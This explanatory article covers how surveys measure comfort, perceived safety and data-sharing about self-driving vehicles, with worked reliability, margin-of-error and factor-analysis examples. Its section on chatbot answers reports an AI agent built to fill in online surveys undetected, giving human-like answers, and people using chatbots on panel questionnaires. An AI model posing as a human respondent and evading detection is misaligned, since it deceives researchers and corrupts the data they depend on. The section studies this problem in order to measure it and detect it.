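# What surveys about self-driving vehicles measure: comfort, perceived safety, willingness to share data, and the biases in the answers

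## How a survey turns a feeling about a vehicle into a number

A self-driving vehicle drives without a person steering or watching the road. Companies already run them as robotaxis, which carry paying passengers, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Austin and other US cities. Most people have never sat in one, so governments, car makers and researchers learn about public opinion largely from surveys. These surveys often measure how comfortable people are with self-driving vehicles, how safe they believe the vehicles are, and whether they would share data.

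Survey measures of comfort, perceived safety and willingness to share data all rest on people's own reports. In *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bedekar (2025) analyzed answers from cyclists and pedestrians in Pittsburgh. He warned that these reports are subjective, that personal prejudice, current events or misread questions may affect them, and that the results could be inconsistent. Such warnings usually don't include an estimate of how large the effects are. There is now enough evidence to test each part of this one, starting with what happens when a person answers a question.

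### Four steps to an answer

Survey methodologists divide answering a question into four steps, which Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues list in *Background Papers* as understanding the question, recalling the relevant facts, making a judgment if the question calls for one, and selecting a response. They use the example of asking whether the respondent has seen a doctor in the past two weeks. One person takes "two weeks" to mean this calendar week and the one before. Another remembers two similar visits as one. Someone who found a visit upsetting may remember it as more recent than it was, and someone embarrassed by a visit may leave it out.

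Unlike a visit to the doctor, an attitude is not an event that a survey answer can be checked against. In *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) applied the four steps to this harder case. They treat an attitude as a network of beliefs, experiences, images and feelings in long-term memory. The respondent works out which attitude the question concerns, retrieves some of its contents, combines them into a judgment and maps the judgment onto one of the options. Hardly anyone retrieves everything. Respondents retrieve a sample that overrepresents whatever comes to mind most easily, which may not be what matters most to them. A person whose attitude has not changed can therefore give different answers on different days, a problem that researchers have studied extensively.

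Consider the item "How comfortable would you feel riding in a robotaxi?", with five options from "very uncomfortable" to "very comfortable".

- **Understanding.** A respondent new to the word may picture a taxi whose driver uses driver assistance, or a car with a safety operator behind the wheel.
- **Recall.** Someone who watched footage of a crash last night thinks of the crash, and forgets the dozen robotaxis that passed without incident that week.
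- **Judgment.** Comfort needs a standard of comparison. Driving oneself, riding with a tired cab driver and staying at home are three different standards, and nothing in the item settles which one applies.
- **Choosing an option.** Two people with the same mild unease may tick "somewhat uncomfortable" and the midpoint. A third, who would hate to seem old-fashioned, ticks something higher.

Pollsters can reduce the bias that comes from the order of the answer options. In a February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) showed the five main options of its comfort question in one order to some respondents and in reverse to others, so that people who tend to pick the first option would not skew the total.

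Earlier questions can interfere with even the first step. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people whether they favored the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before the US Congress. After unrelated questions, 12.5% were in favor, compared with 27.5% immediately after a block of questions about inflation. Fewer people also said they did not know. The same inflation questions had no such effect when scattered through the questionnaire (8.8% in favor). Respondents had apparently guessed from the neighboring questions that the bill was a measure against inflation. In a replication with a different unfamiliar issue, wording that made the issue clear removed the effect. Self-driving vehicles are better known than that bill was, but respondents may still guess what the term means from nearby questions if an item leaves it undefined.

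The four steps work better as a checklist of places where error can enter than as a description of how people think. U.S. Census Bureau (2006) noted that little research had shown that respondents go through the sequence, and Tourangeau and colleagues acknowledge that some people choose an answer before the interviewer has finished the question.

### True attitude, bias and random error

Whatever goes wrong on the way, the result is a single tick, and a simple model splits it into parts:

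answer = true attitude + bias + random error

Random error is the part of an answer that would change if the same person answered again, because of a slip of the finger, a passing mood, or the particular memory that came to mind. It tends to average out to zero over many answers on a scale, while bias pushes answers in one direction and so remains in the average. *Deflation-Corrected Estimators of Reliability* sets out the classical model in test theory, which has only two terms, a true score and an error. The name "true score" is misleading, because it means only the average answer the person would give over many repetitions, including any constant bias.

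From that model comes the definition of reliability, here in the form that *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* gives:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed answers

Variance measures how widely values spread around their average. If answers to a comfort item have a variance of 1.5, and random error accounts for 0.6 of it, the remaining 0.9 counts as real differences between people, and the reliability is 0.9 ÷ 1.5, or 0.60. If everybody answers one point too low, the spread stays the same, so the reliability is still 0.60 although every answer is wrong. If only people who distrust computers consistently rate the vehicle too low, their bias counts as a real difference between them and other people, and reliability may even rise.

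Validity, which is separate from reliability, is whether an item measures the construct it is supposed to measure. For *Assessing acceptance of electric automated vehicles after exposure*, Zoellick, Kuhlmey and colleagues (2019) gave a 36-item questionnaire to 125 people who had just stepped off a self-driving shuttle on a hospital campus in Berlin. It had scales for acceptance, trust, perceived safety, intention to use and four emotions. Reliability was at least 0.69 for almost all the scales, so the riders answered consistently enough. But when the team ran a factor analysis, a method for seeing which items go together statistically, the items did not fall into the expected groups, so it is doubtful that the scales measured separate things.

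Comparisons between groups need the same care. *Measurement*, a chapter on aging and self-report, points out that an age difference in answers can be a true difference, a difference in how older and younger people deal with the question, or an unknown mixture of the two. If a survey finds that younger people rate self-driving vehicles as safer, any of the three could explain it.

### How unreliable answers weaken a correlation

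Many studies are after links between measures, for instance whether people who think the vehicles safe are also readier to share data. Random error makes every such link look weaker than it is. The formula goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, and Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, gives it as

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

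If perceived safety and willingness to share data truly correlate at 0.60, and the survey items measuring them have reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.50, the researcher will see a correlation of about 0.35, which is 0.60 multiplied by the square root of 0.70 × 0.50. The share of variance that two measures have in common is the square of their correlation, so here it falls from 36% to about 13%.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. In an example from *Towards the Validation of Executive Functioning Assessments*, an observed correlation of 0.50 with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70 implies a true correlation of 0.67. This correction depends on accurate reliabilities, which researchers mostly estimate with coefficient alpha. Ellis describes alpha as generally a lower bound, so dividing by it can make the corrected correlation too high. Alpha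 also rises with the number of items. Ellis constructs a test from two unrelated halves and finds that alpha is 0.35 with four items and 0.80 with twenty items of the same kind, even though the two halves are still unrelated.

Low reliability is the biggest problem in opinion polls, which often measure each construct with a single item. Adding similar items raises reliability. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, k items that each have reliability r have a combined reliability of kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r), so four items at 0.50 reach 0.80 together. *Comparison of different reliability estimation methods for single-item assessment* describes the usual way to estimate a single item's reliability. Researchers correlate the item with a longer scale for the same construct, assume that the two would correlate perfectly if neither contained any error, and solve for the item's reliability. A correlation of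 0.60 with a scale of reliability 0.80 gives 0.60² ÷ 0.80, or 0.45. The assumption rarely holds exactly, so the method tends to underestimate the reliability of single items.

A survey item with a reliability of 0.45 cannot be expected to correlate above about 0.67 with anything, even a perfect record of who took a robotaxi. A modest correlation between stated comfort and later behavior is therefore weak evidence that comfort does not matter.

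### The margin of error and what it leaves out

Another error arises because pollsters question some people and not everyone. For a simple random sample of n people in which a share p gives some answer,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If 50% of 1,000 respondents give a particular answer, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error, about 3.1 points either way.

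News stories more often concern a change between two polls, and that has a larger margin. Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*, gives the standard error for two independent samples:

standard error of the difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

Suppose that 60% of 1,000 people are afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle one year, and 64% of a different 1,000 are the next. The standard error of the difference is 2.2 points and the margin of error is 4.3, so chance alone could account for the four-point rise. Estimates for subgroups are less precise. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), from AAPOR, the American association of pollsters, gives a margin of 6.9 points for 200 people within a poll of 1,000.

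Weighting widens the margin of error further. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily to make up for groups that answer less often, and this adds variability, as Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains. A simple random sample of 5,119 adults, the size of Pew's February 2026 survey, would have a margin of 1.4 points. Pew reports 1.6, roughly what a simple random sample of 3,750 would give.

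None of these formulas contains a term for bias. If an item has a bias of five points, the typical total error is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error, and a bigger sample soon stops helping:

| Respondents | Standard error (points) | Bias (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.0 |
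| 100,000 | 0.2 | 5 | 5.0 |

This happened with surveys of Covid-19 vaccination, which, unlike attitude surveys, could be checked against official counts of doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with those counts. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was no more accurate in April 2021 than a simple random sample of ten people, and in May it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high in May. An Axios–Ipsos poll of about 1,000 people, from a panel that Ipsos recruits through random postal addresses, was off by 4.2 points that month, and its margin of error covered the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

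A biased survey can get the trend wrong. Subtracting one year's figure from the next removes a bias only if the bias is constant, and in the vaccine surveys it grew from a few points in January to those 14 and 17 points in May.

It is hard to say how much error a typical poll has beyond its stated margin. *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that US election polls from 1998 to 2014 missed by about twice what their reported margins implied. It warns against applying that factor everywhere, because small, careful random samples tend to do better than huge haphazard ones. The error is also harder to measure in a survey about comfort with self-driving vehicles than in an election poll, because there is no final count to compare the answers with.

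Even accidental mistakes can bias the result of a yes-or-no question. In Pew's survey, 5% answered yes to "Do you ever ride in a driverless car". If two in every hundred respondents had ticked the wrong box, a true share of 3.1% would have come out as 5%, because far more people could answer yes by mistake than no. *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, by Batur and Pendyala, puts the share of US adults who had taken a ride at roughly 7%, based on a survey of 8,567 people in February and March 2026. With random samples of these sizes, chance would explain a gap of about one point, but the gap is two. The wording may account for some of it, since a person who took one ride on holiday could fairly answer no to "Do you ever ride".

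### Kinds of survey and kinds of sample

In *Understanding Surveys of Public Sentiment Regarding Automated Vehicles*, a review for the US Department of Transportation, Hassol, Perlman and colleagues (2019) examined 22 surveys by 15 organizations or partnerships. They advised caution with the results, partly because the terms and definitions varied so much. Most surveys that make headlines are opinion polls with a few items and a national sample. Academic questionnaires use more items to measure each construct, and researchers sometimes test the items themselves. For *Establishing Face and Content Validity of a Survey*, researchers tested 40 items on automated vehicles with a focus group to see whether ordinary people understood them, then had seven experts rate their relevance.

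In a choice experiment, respondents choose between imaginary trips that differ in features such as cost and waiting time, and researchers use the choices to estimate how much each feature is worth to people. Zoellick and colleagues quote one research team that suspected its own choice data suffered from "hypothetical bias" because respondents spent no real money, and they doubt whether a stated willingness to pay US$5,857 for a high level of automation would lead to purchases.

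How people get into the sample matters as much as their answers. In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection, and AAPOR holds that a margin of sampling error applies only to such samples. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) uses one for its yearly survey of Americans aged 16 and over, which has included the same questions about vehicle automation since 2019. The respondents belong to an online panel, a standing pool of people whom the panel's operator recruited through random telephone numbers and addresses. The motoring organization AAA also uses a probability-based panel. According to AAA's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, the panel covers about 97% of US households, and 888 of the 1,095 adults interviewed in January 2025 qualified for the study.

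A convenience sample consists of people who were easy to reach or who chose to take part. The Berlin riders surveyed were a convenience sample because they had come to a public science night and decided to board the shuttle. They made up 23% of the 535 people who rode that day. Many academic studies also draw convenience samples from opt-in panels such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where people sign up to answer questionnaires for pay.

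### Answers from chatbots

Since 2025, researchers have argued over how many answers in online panels come from people. That year, the political scientist Sean Westwood published a paper on an AI agent he had built. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the agent evaded detection and its survey answers were indistinguishable from a human's. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected that the alarm treated different cases as one: a person may ask a chatbot for help with an answer, a person may give an AI agent the survey link, or an agent may hold its own panel account and go unnoticed for months. Nobody in that debate had tested the third case. One of the five critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

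Prolific also paid for the broadest test so far of fully automated answers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve sample providers, and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. The flagged answers were worse than those current chatbots gave to the same survey, which suggests that older kinds of scripts produced them. Westwood declined to join the study and noted that outsiders cannot check the tool.

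Chatbot use is harder to detect, and earlier estimates of how common it is ranged from 0 to 35%. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly users, with 712,930 questionnaires and tasks that the workers submitted between December 2022 and February 2026. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those. Most of the 408 workers also used other AI services, which the histories don't cover, so the true rate for this group may be higher. But people who use ChatGPT every week are presumably more likely than most to use it on a survey.

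This conflicts less with the high estimates than it seems to, because those estimates count people. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a finding that around a third of Prolific respondents in summer 2024 used AI for open-ended answers. Among the workers Sehgal and colleagues studied, 68% had used ChatGPT on a submission at least once.

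Respondents can also use AI to answer tick-box surveys about vehicles. Around half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other closed answers, but Prolific's detector screens only open-ended ones. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran experiments with 250 participants on Prolific and MTurk and found that asking people not to use AI had a limited effect. They recommend tracking keystrokes, but this is of little use when respondents only click.

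If 1% of answers are not the respondent's own, they can change a reported percentage by at most one point, which is less than the margin of error in a poll of 1,000. At MTurk's 16%, they can change it by up to 16 points, and a larger sample would not lower that limit.

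## Comfort

In surveys about self-driving vehicles, "comfortable" can mean physical ease during a ride, absence of anxiety, willingness to get in, ease when the vehicles are nearby, or approval of their presence in a city. Even a careful, honest respondent has to decide which meaning to use, and a person can easily be comfortable in one sense but not another. A nervous person may take a robotaxi because it is the only way home, and someone who enjoyed a ride may still want the city to ban the service because of job losses.

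### What the items ask

A poll of the general public can't measure physical ease, which depends on braking, cornering, seats and motion sickness. Only a passenger can answer a question such as "Did the vehicle brake smoothly?", and Pew Research Center found that more than nine in ten US adults have never ridden in a driverless car.

Items about anxiety use words such as "nervous". In an older YouGov poll, 58% of US consumers and 62% of British consumers were nervous about the prospect of driverless vehicles. In *Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles*, Tennant, Stares and Howard (2019) asked European drivers whether they agreed with the statement "I would feel uncomfortable if I wasn't in control of my car".

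Items about willingness ask what the respondent would do. In a late 2021 Pew survey of 4,631 US adults, more than 60% said they would "probably or definitely" avoid riding in a driverless car, according to HealthDay. Some items mix willingness with feeling. When YouGov asked 1,000 British adults about driverless taxis, 59% said they would not feel comfortable riding in one "under any circumstances", an answer about comfort that also sounds like a refusal to ride.

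To measure how comfortable people are sharing the road with self-driving vehicles, Tennant and colleagues asked, "How would you feel about driving on roads alongside autonomous (driverless) cars?" A question about comfort can also measure approval. The law firm Kennedys, in an item that Tennant and colleagues quote, asked how comfortable people would be if owning a driverless vehicle "were allowed", which is close to asking whether the law should permit it.

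Unwillingness to ride can also reflect disapproval. *Britons avoid driverless cars despite major brands launching trials across London soon* (Visavadia, 2026) describes a January 2026 survey for the comparison site Go.Compare in which nearly one in three respondents said they would avoid driverless taxis because they oppose replacing human drivers. A smoother or safer ride would not remove that objection.

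The choice of item can matter more than the choice of country. YouGov's figures for the US and Britain show how much:

| Answer | US | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous about the prospect of driverless vehicles | 58% | 62% |
| Not comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances | 53% | 59% |
| Would pick a taxi with a human driver at the same price and convenience | 78% | 85% |

The two countries differ by four to seven points in each row, but the answers within each country differ by about 25 points. The nervousness figures are older than those in the other two rows, which come from a single poll in each country. YouGov's American poll surveyed 1,002 adults. People who are comfortable with both options may still choose a human driver for other reasons, for example to get help with a suitcase.

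### YouGov's study of eight countries

YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars, buses, trains and metros?* (November 2026) covered Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Singapore, Spain and the US. Britons were the most wary, with 73% uncomfortable about driverless cars. Most of the other countries also leaned towards discomfort, but Singapore was an exception, with 43% positive, according to AutoSpies' *The Verdict Is In And The Brits Lead The World In Detesting* (2026).

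Press coverage gave the British figure two meanings. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) introduces the result as discomfort about riding in a driverless car, but its opening, which AutoSpies reprinted, describes the 73% as discomfort with driverless cars "being allowed on UK roads". A reader could take the number as a forecast of demand for robotaxis or as a measure of support for a ban. Jervis adds that Britons fear job losses most, which is a reason to oppose the cars rather than to feel uneasy inside one.

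An earlier YouGov poll also found that 73% of Britons were uncomfortable, in that case with being a passenger in a self-driving car. The matching figures are evidence of stable opinion only if both polls asked the same question.

Comfort also depends on the kind of vehicle. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that most Londoners feel uncomfortable about self-driving cars, although they tend to believe the cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. But YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* reports that most would be comfortable riding self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board.

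Trains run on fixed tracks, away from pedestrians and other traffic. Driverless trains are also familiar, since the Docklands Light Railway has carried Londoners without a driver in a cab since 1987. Comparing cars with trains cannot separate the effects of these two differences on comfort. Comparing trains with and without staff is more informative because only the staffing changes, and it suggests that part of the unease comes from having nobody to ask for help.

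### What one question can say about countries

Britons were also more wary than others in two surveys that worded their questions differently from YouGov's, so YouGov's wording probably does not explain the result. *Britons lag behind rest of world in support for driverless cars* (Smyth, 2019) reports a Kennedys poll of more than 6,000 people in six territories, including Singapore, in which Britons were the least supportive. In a 2016 survey by Tennant and colleagues, 55% of British drivers were uncomfortable with using a driverless car, compared with 43% of drivers in ten other European countries.

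It is harder to say how much nationality matters. The best evidence comes from the International Social Survey Programme, in which research institutes around the world ask the same questions. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analyzed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries to the question "How comfortable would you be being transported in a driverless car?" They counted answers of 0 to 3 on a scale from 0 to 10 as uncomfortable, and the share of uncomfortable respondents averaged 57% across countries. Respondents in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most, and those in the Philippines were the least comfortable.

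Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes. The rest was between people living in the same country. To get this share, Bautista and colleagues used a multilevel logistic model, for which the standard formula is

share due to country = variance between countries ÷ (variance between countries + 3.29)

where 3.29 is the fixed variance that such a model assigns to individuals. A small share sounds as if countries hardly differ, but that does not follow. With a share of 6%, the variance between countries is 0.21, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.46 on the model's scale. If 57% are uncomfortable in a typical country, a country one standard deviation more comfortable would have about 46%, and one equally far in the other direction about 68%. A gap of 22 points is plenty for a headline. But knowing that someone is British or Japanese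 still says little about how that person will answer.

Part of any gap between countries may come from the survey itself. "Comfortable" has no exact equivalent in every language, and a German translator has to choose between a word for feeling at ease and a word for physical comfort. Samples also differ. In an 18-market YouGov poll, the respondents in Mexico and India were all from cities. The fieldwork that Bautista and colleagues used was online in some countries but not in others. It ran from late 2022 to early 2026, so people answered at different stages of the technology's arrival.

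A question about comfort does not measure willingness to ride. In YouGov's study, more Germans were uncomfortable than comfortable, yet three months earlier 56% of Germans had said they would get into a self-driving taxi, according to *Bitkom zu autonomen Fahrdiensten* (2026), a release from the trade association of Germany's digital industry. Bitkom's members have an interest in a high number, but the two results can still both be right, because people do get into vehicles that make them uneasy.

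### Riding in one and driving beside one

Most surveys ask about riding in self-driving vehicles, although most people will encounter them from the outside long before they ride in one. Tennant and colleagues therefore asked about both. The market research company Toluna questioned 11,827 drivers online in July and August 2016, in Belgium, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Serbia, Spain, Sweden and the UK. The tyre maker Goodyear paid for the survey. The respondents came from an opt-in panel, with quotas for age and gender, so they are not a random sample of drivers.

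Across the 11 countries, 44% were uncomfortable with using a driverless car and 26% were comfortable. For driving alongside one, the figures were 41% and 29%. Britain differed from the rest:

| | Uncomfortable | Neither | Comfortable | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using one, UK | 55% | 14% | 25% | 6% |
| Using one, other ten countries | 43% | 20% | 27% | 11% |
| Driving alongside, UK | 55% | 13% | 28% | 4% |
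| Driving alongside, other ten countries | 39% | 22% | 30% | 9% |

British drivers were about as likely as others to be comfortable, but more of them were uncomfortable, and fewer were neutral or said they didn't know. A headline based only on the comfortable share would have shown almost no difference between Britain and its neighbors.

In the item about riding, respondents said how they would feel about "using an autonomous (driverless) car instead of driving a traditional car", so they were comparing a driverless car with driving themselves. Someone who loves to drive could say that would be uncomfortable without fearing the technology. Taxi passengers don't drive anyway, so the results may not carry over to robotaxis.

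Answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.82. Random error weakens correlations, so the underlying correlation must be higher. If each item had a reliability of 0.85, it would be 0.96. This could mean that drivers hardly distinguished between being inside the car and being next to it. Tennant and colleagues suggest instead that people may have kept their second answer consistent with their first, since everybody answered the question about driving alongside first. Swapping the order for half of the sample would have helped to tell which explanation is right. Few of these drivers can have encountered a self-driving car in 2016, and the two attitudes may diverge as such encounters become common.

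### The combined score

For most of their analysis, Tennant and colleagues replaced the two comfort answers with a single score for "perceptions of AVs" (autonomous vehicles). After each comfort question, drivers had rated their agreement with possible reasons for their answer, 17 statements in all. The team chose among these statements using principal components analysis, which finds items whose answers rise and fall together. They reversed the ratings for negative statements and averaged each driver's ratings to give a score from 1 (sceptical) to 5 (enthusiastic). The mean score was 2.60.

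The score draws on a list that mixes beliefs about accidents, a moral principle ("humans should be in control of their vehicles at all times"), the pleasure of driving and unease at losing control, but it excludes the comfort answers themselves. A driver who strongly agrees both that self-driving cars would be safer and that humans should always be in control gets a 5 and a 1, which average 3, the same as a driver with no view on either. The score also combines attitudes to riding in a self-driving car with attitudes to driving alongside one, so it cannot be used to identify a driver who would happily ride in such a car but dreads meeting one at a junction.

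"Don't know" answers are also left out of the score. A driver with an opinion on only a few statements is scored on those few, and the score looks as reliable as anyone else's. Coefficient alpha was 0.88, which is high, but alpha can be high even when the statements measure different things. Three of the statements also appear almost word for word in both lists, and any repeats kept in the score raise alpha.

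Drivers who described themselves as considerate towards others on the road tended to be less enthusiastic about self-driving cars (a correlation of −0.20). Yet when Tennant and colleagues asked them to imagine a self-driving car stuck behind a parked truck, these drivers were more likely than inconsiderate ones to reject the idea of not helping it. These were only stated intentions, but they suggest that people's attitudes towards self-driving cars may not predict how they will treat them on the road.

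### Stated comfort and actual rides

Los Angeles is a good place to compare what people say about robotaxis with what they do, because Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has been open to the public there since November 2024. Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February 20 and May 10, 2026. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% had used a robotaxi in the previous year, while 28% had used ordinary ride-hailing such as Uber or Lyft.

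Factors other than discomfort could help explain why only 5% of residents had ridden in a robotaxi. USC Dornsife (2026) reports that 72% had not used ordinary ride-hailing either, and that its use had fallen from 32% in the previous round to 28%. If all the robotaxi riders also used ride-hailing, they would make up 18% of ride-hailing customers. That is an upper limit, since some may use only robotaxis. Waymo also serves only part of a very large county, so a resident far outside its area could be comfortable with robotaxis and never ride in one.

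National surveys also show that more people would be comfortable riding in a driverless car than have ridden in one. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 7% of US adults would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, 16% would be somewhat comfortable, and 71% would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable. Only 5% had ridden in one. Even if all of those riders were comfortable, another 18% of adults were at least somewhat comfortable but had never ridden, more than three times the number of riders. Lack of awareness doesn't explain this gap, because the TBD National Center found in the same months that 81% of Americans know self-driving ride-hailing exists. For most people, the simplest explanation is that no robotaxi operates where they live.

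A robotaxi service can also be busy despite widespread discomfort. CoMotion's *Robotaxis’ public opinion problem* describes a survey in which 53% of US residents said they would never ride in a self-driving taxi and another 26% were not considering it. Only 19% said that a fare $5 lower would persuade them to choose one. CoMotion notes that Waymo has nevertheless had no trouble finding customers in San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin. A robotaxi company doesn't need a majority to ride. Los Angeles County has more than seven million adults, so even 5% of them would be over 350,000 people.

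Opinion of a company and willingness to use its service can even move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that during 2026, Americans' impression of Waymo worsened while more of them would consider using it. Expansion into new cities could produce both changes by giving more people a practical reason to consider the service and more people something to dislike about it.

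The surveys above show that stated comfort is a poor guide to the number of rides, but they cannot show whether comfortable people ride more than uncomfortable people with the same access. They compare different people's feelings and rides at one moment, mostly across places with different access. A proper test would record the comfort of people who live inside a service area and count their rides over the following year.

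### Why riders are more comfortable

People who have ridden in a driverless car feel more comfortable about it than people who haven't, as Pew Research Center found. Companies would like to conclude that a ride wins people over. But riders choose to ride, and those who were comfortable beforehand are likelier to make that choice. The gap between the groups therefore has two parts:

observed gap = effect of the ride on riders + gap that would exist without any rides

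The last term is called selection, and it can produce a large gap on its own. For example, if 200 of 1,000 people are comfortable, and 15% of them take a ride but only 2.5% of the others do, there will be 50 riders, 30 of them already comfortable. If riding changes nobody's mind, 60% of riders will be comfortable, compared with 18% of non-riders (170 of 950), a gap of 42 points.

The data show signs of selection. In Los Angeles, younger residents and those with a bachelor's degree were more likely to use robotaxis, MyNewsLA reports. The same kinds of people also view the vehicles more favorably. In a 2026 poll of San Francisco residents, people under 65 were somewhat more open to them than older people, and graduates a little more than non-graduates, according to Mass Transit. These differences were small, so age and education can explain only part of a large gap. Curiosity, a taste for gadgets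 or a lack of worry may matter more, but pollsters can adjust for these traits only if they asked about them.

Comparing areas with and without robotaxis avoids some of this self-selection, since few people choose where to live based on robotaxis. InsideEVs reports a survey in which 56% of women living in Waymo's service areas were more concerned about the safety of self-driving technology than about harassment or assault by human drivers, compared with 69% of women elsewhere. The 13-point gap may be due to seeing the vehicles regularly, the kind of city Waymo picks, or a greater fear of human drivers in big cities. That fear would lower the percentage even if nobody became more comfortable with the technology. Surveying the same people before and after a ride removes the differences between riders and non-riders, but the results still depend on who agrees to ride.

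## Perceived safety

Researchers define perceived safety in ways that overlap with comfort. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2021) lists several definitions from earlier work. One is a feeling of security in leaving one's welfare to a machine, and another is a belief about how the vehicle will affect one's well-being. A third includes feeling relaxed and comfortable. A fourth covers only accidental harm, not assault.

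Survey items about safety mostly measure one of four things:

- **A feeling.** How safe would you feel in the vehicle, or near it?
- **A belief about crashes.** How likely is the vehicle to hurt someone?
- **A comparison.** Is it safer than a human driver?
- **A demand.** How safe should it be before companies may put it on the road?

A person can rate a vehicle as safe but still fear it or think it isn't safe enough to allow. Many people who know that flying is safer than driving are still frightened during takeoff, and someone who thinks a robotaxi drives better than most people may still want it banned until it causes no deaths.

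YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) surveyed 1,112 US adults in May. It included questions of the first three kinds and one about regulation that comes close to the fourth.

| What the item measures | Question (shortened) | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | How safe would you feel as a passenger in a driverless car? | 29% safe, 61% unsafe, 11% not sure |
| Belief | Would widespread use change the number of people killed or injured in traffic? | 21% decrease, 34% increase, 16% no difference, 29% not sure |
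| Comparison | Which is currently safer to ride in? | 7% a driverless car, 65% a car driven by an average person, 12% no difference, 15% not sure |
| Demand (roughly) | Should driverless cars be more or less regulated? | 71% more, 6% less, 11% no change, 12% not sure |

A journalist could use this one survey to report that 29%, 21% or 7% of Americans think driverless cars are safe.

Since 61% would feel unsafe but only 34% expect more deaths and injuries, at least 27% would feel unsafe without expecting more people to be hurt. Many of them may have no view on casualties. Almost everyone can say how they feel, but forecasting road deaths takes knowledge that most people lack, which would explain why "not sure" was so much more common on the question about deaths and injuries.

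Feeling and belief also differ in YouGov's London poll, where some people are uncomfortable with self-driving cars but expect them to become as safe as human-driven ones. These answers are consistent because the discomfort is about cars now and the expectation is about the future. In the US survey, 65% thought an average human driver was safer than a self-driving car today, and 34% thought this would be true in 50 years.

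Feelings of safety also need a baseline. 62% of YouGov's American respondents said they would feel unsafe as pedestrians in a city with driverless cars, but 26% said the same about a city without them, so the cars account for at most 36 percentage points. "Safe" can also mean safe from other people. When asked about the advantages of driverless taxis, 29% chose less risk of harm from a human driver, while only 17% chose fewer accidents.

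Lists of concerns measure how people rank safety against other worries. In GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), a June survey for the Greater London Authority, 41% of 1,053 Londoners named road danger or the risk of collisions as a main concern. Respondents could choose up to three concerns, so someone who thinks crashes are likely might still not choose collisions if job losses and two other concerns seem worse.

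### How factor analysis tests whether safety is separate

Researchers test whether perceived safety is separate from comfort, trust and general liking by checking which answers correlate. Suppose a questionnaire has two items about crashes and two about fun. If people's answers about crashes are unrelated to their answers about fun, the items form two groups, and researchers need two factors to describe them. If people who agree with any one of the four items tend to agree with all of them, one factor is enough.

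Each item has a loading, which in the one-factor case is its correlation with the factor. The square of the loading is the share of the item's variance that the factor explains, so a loading of 0.80 means 64%. Researchers also report how much of the variance in the whole questionnaire the factor explains. In the simplest case, where every pair of k items has the same correlation r,

share explained by the first factor = (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

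With 41 unrelated items, the share is only 2%. If they all correlate at 0.53, it is 54%.

### The study of 116 countries

Nordhoff, de Winter and colleagues (2018), in *Acceptance of Driverless Vehicles*, used principal components analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, on one of the broadest surveys in the field. In April 2015 they recruited people through CrowdFlower, a website for small paid tasks, and paid each of them €0.20 to answer 94 questions in English. Respondents read a description and saw photographs of a small electric shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals. The team kept 7,755 of the 10,000 completed questionnaires, and those came from 116 countries. The dropped questionnaires included 848 from people who had given the same answer to two statements with opposite meanings.

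The first component explained 19.6% of the variance in 58 survey items, and the second explained only 6.0%. The team called the first component general acceptance and scored every respondent on it. Items about usefulness had the highest loadings (0.72 and 0.73), and loadings for items about trust ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The total share of variance explained is low partly because the items covered such varied topics, including wanting to drive faster than 300 km/h.

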